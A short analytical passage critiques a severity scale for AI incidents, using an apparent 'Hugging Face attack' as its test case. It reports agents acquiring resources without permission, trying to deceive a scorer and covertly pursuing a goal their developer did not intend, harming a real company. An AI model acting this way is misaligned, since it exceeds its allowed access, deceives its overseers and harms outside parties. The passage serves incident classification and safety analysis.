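The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired resources without permission, tried to deceive a scorer, covertly pursued a goal their developer didn't intend, and harmed a real company, which matches most of Level 4. The levels are defined as if a test's effects always stay within the test. The scale also doesn't specify whether Level 4 requires all its conditions or only some, which matters because Level 5 describes a loss of control already under way.
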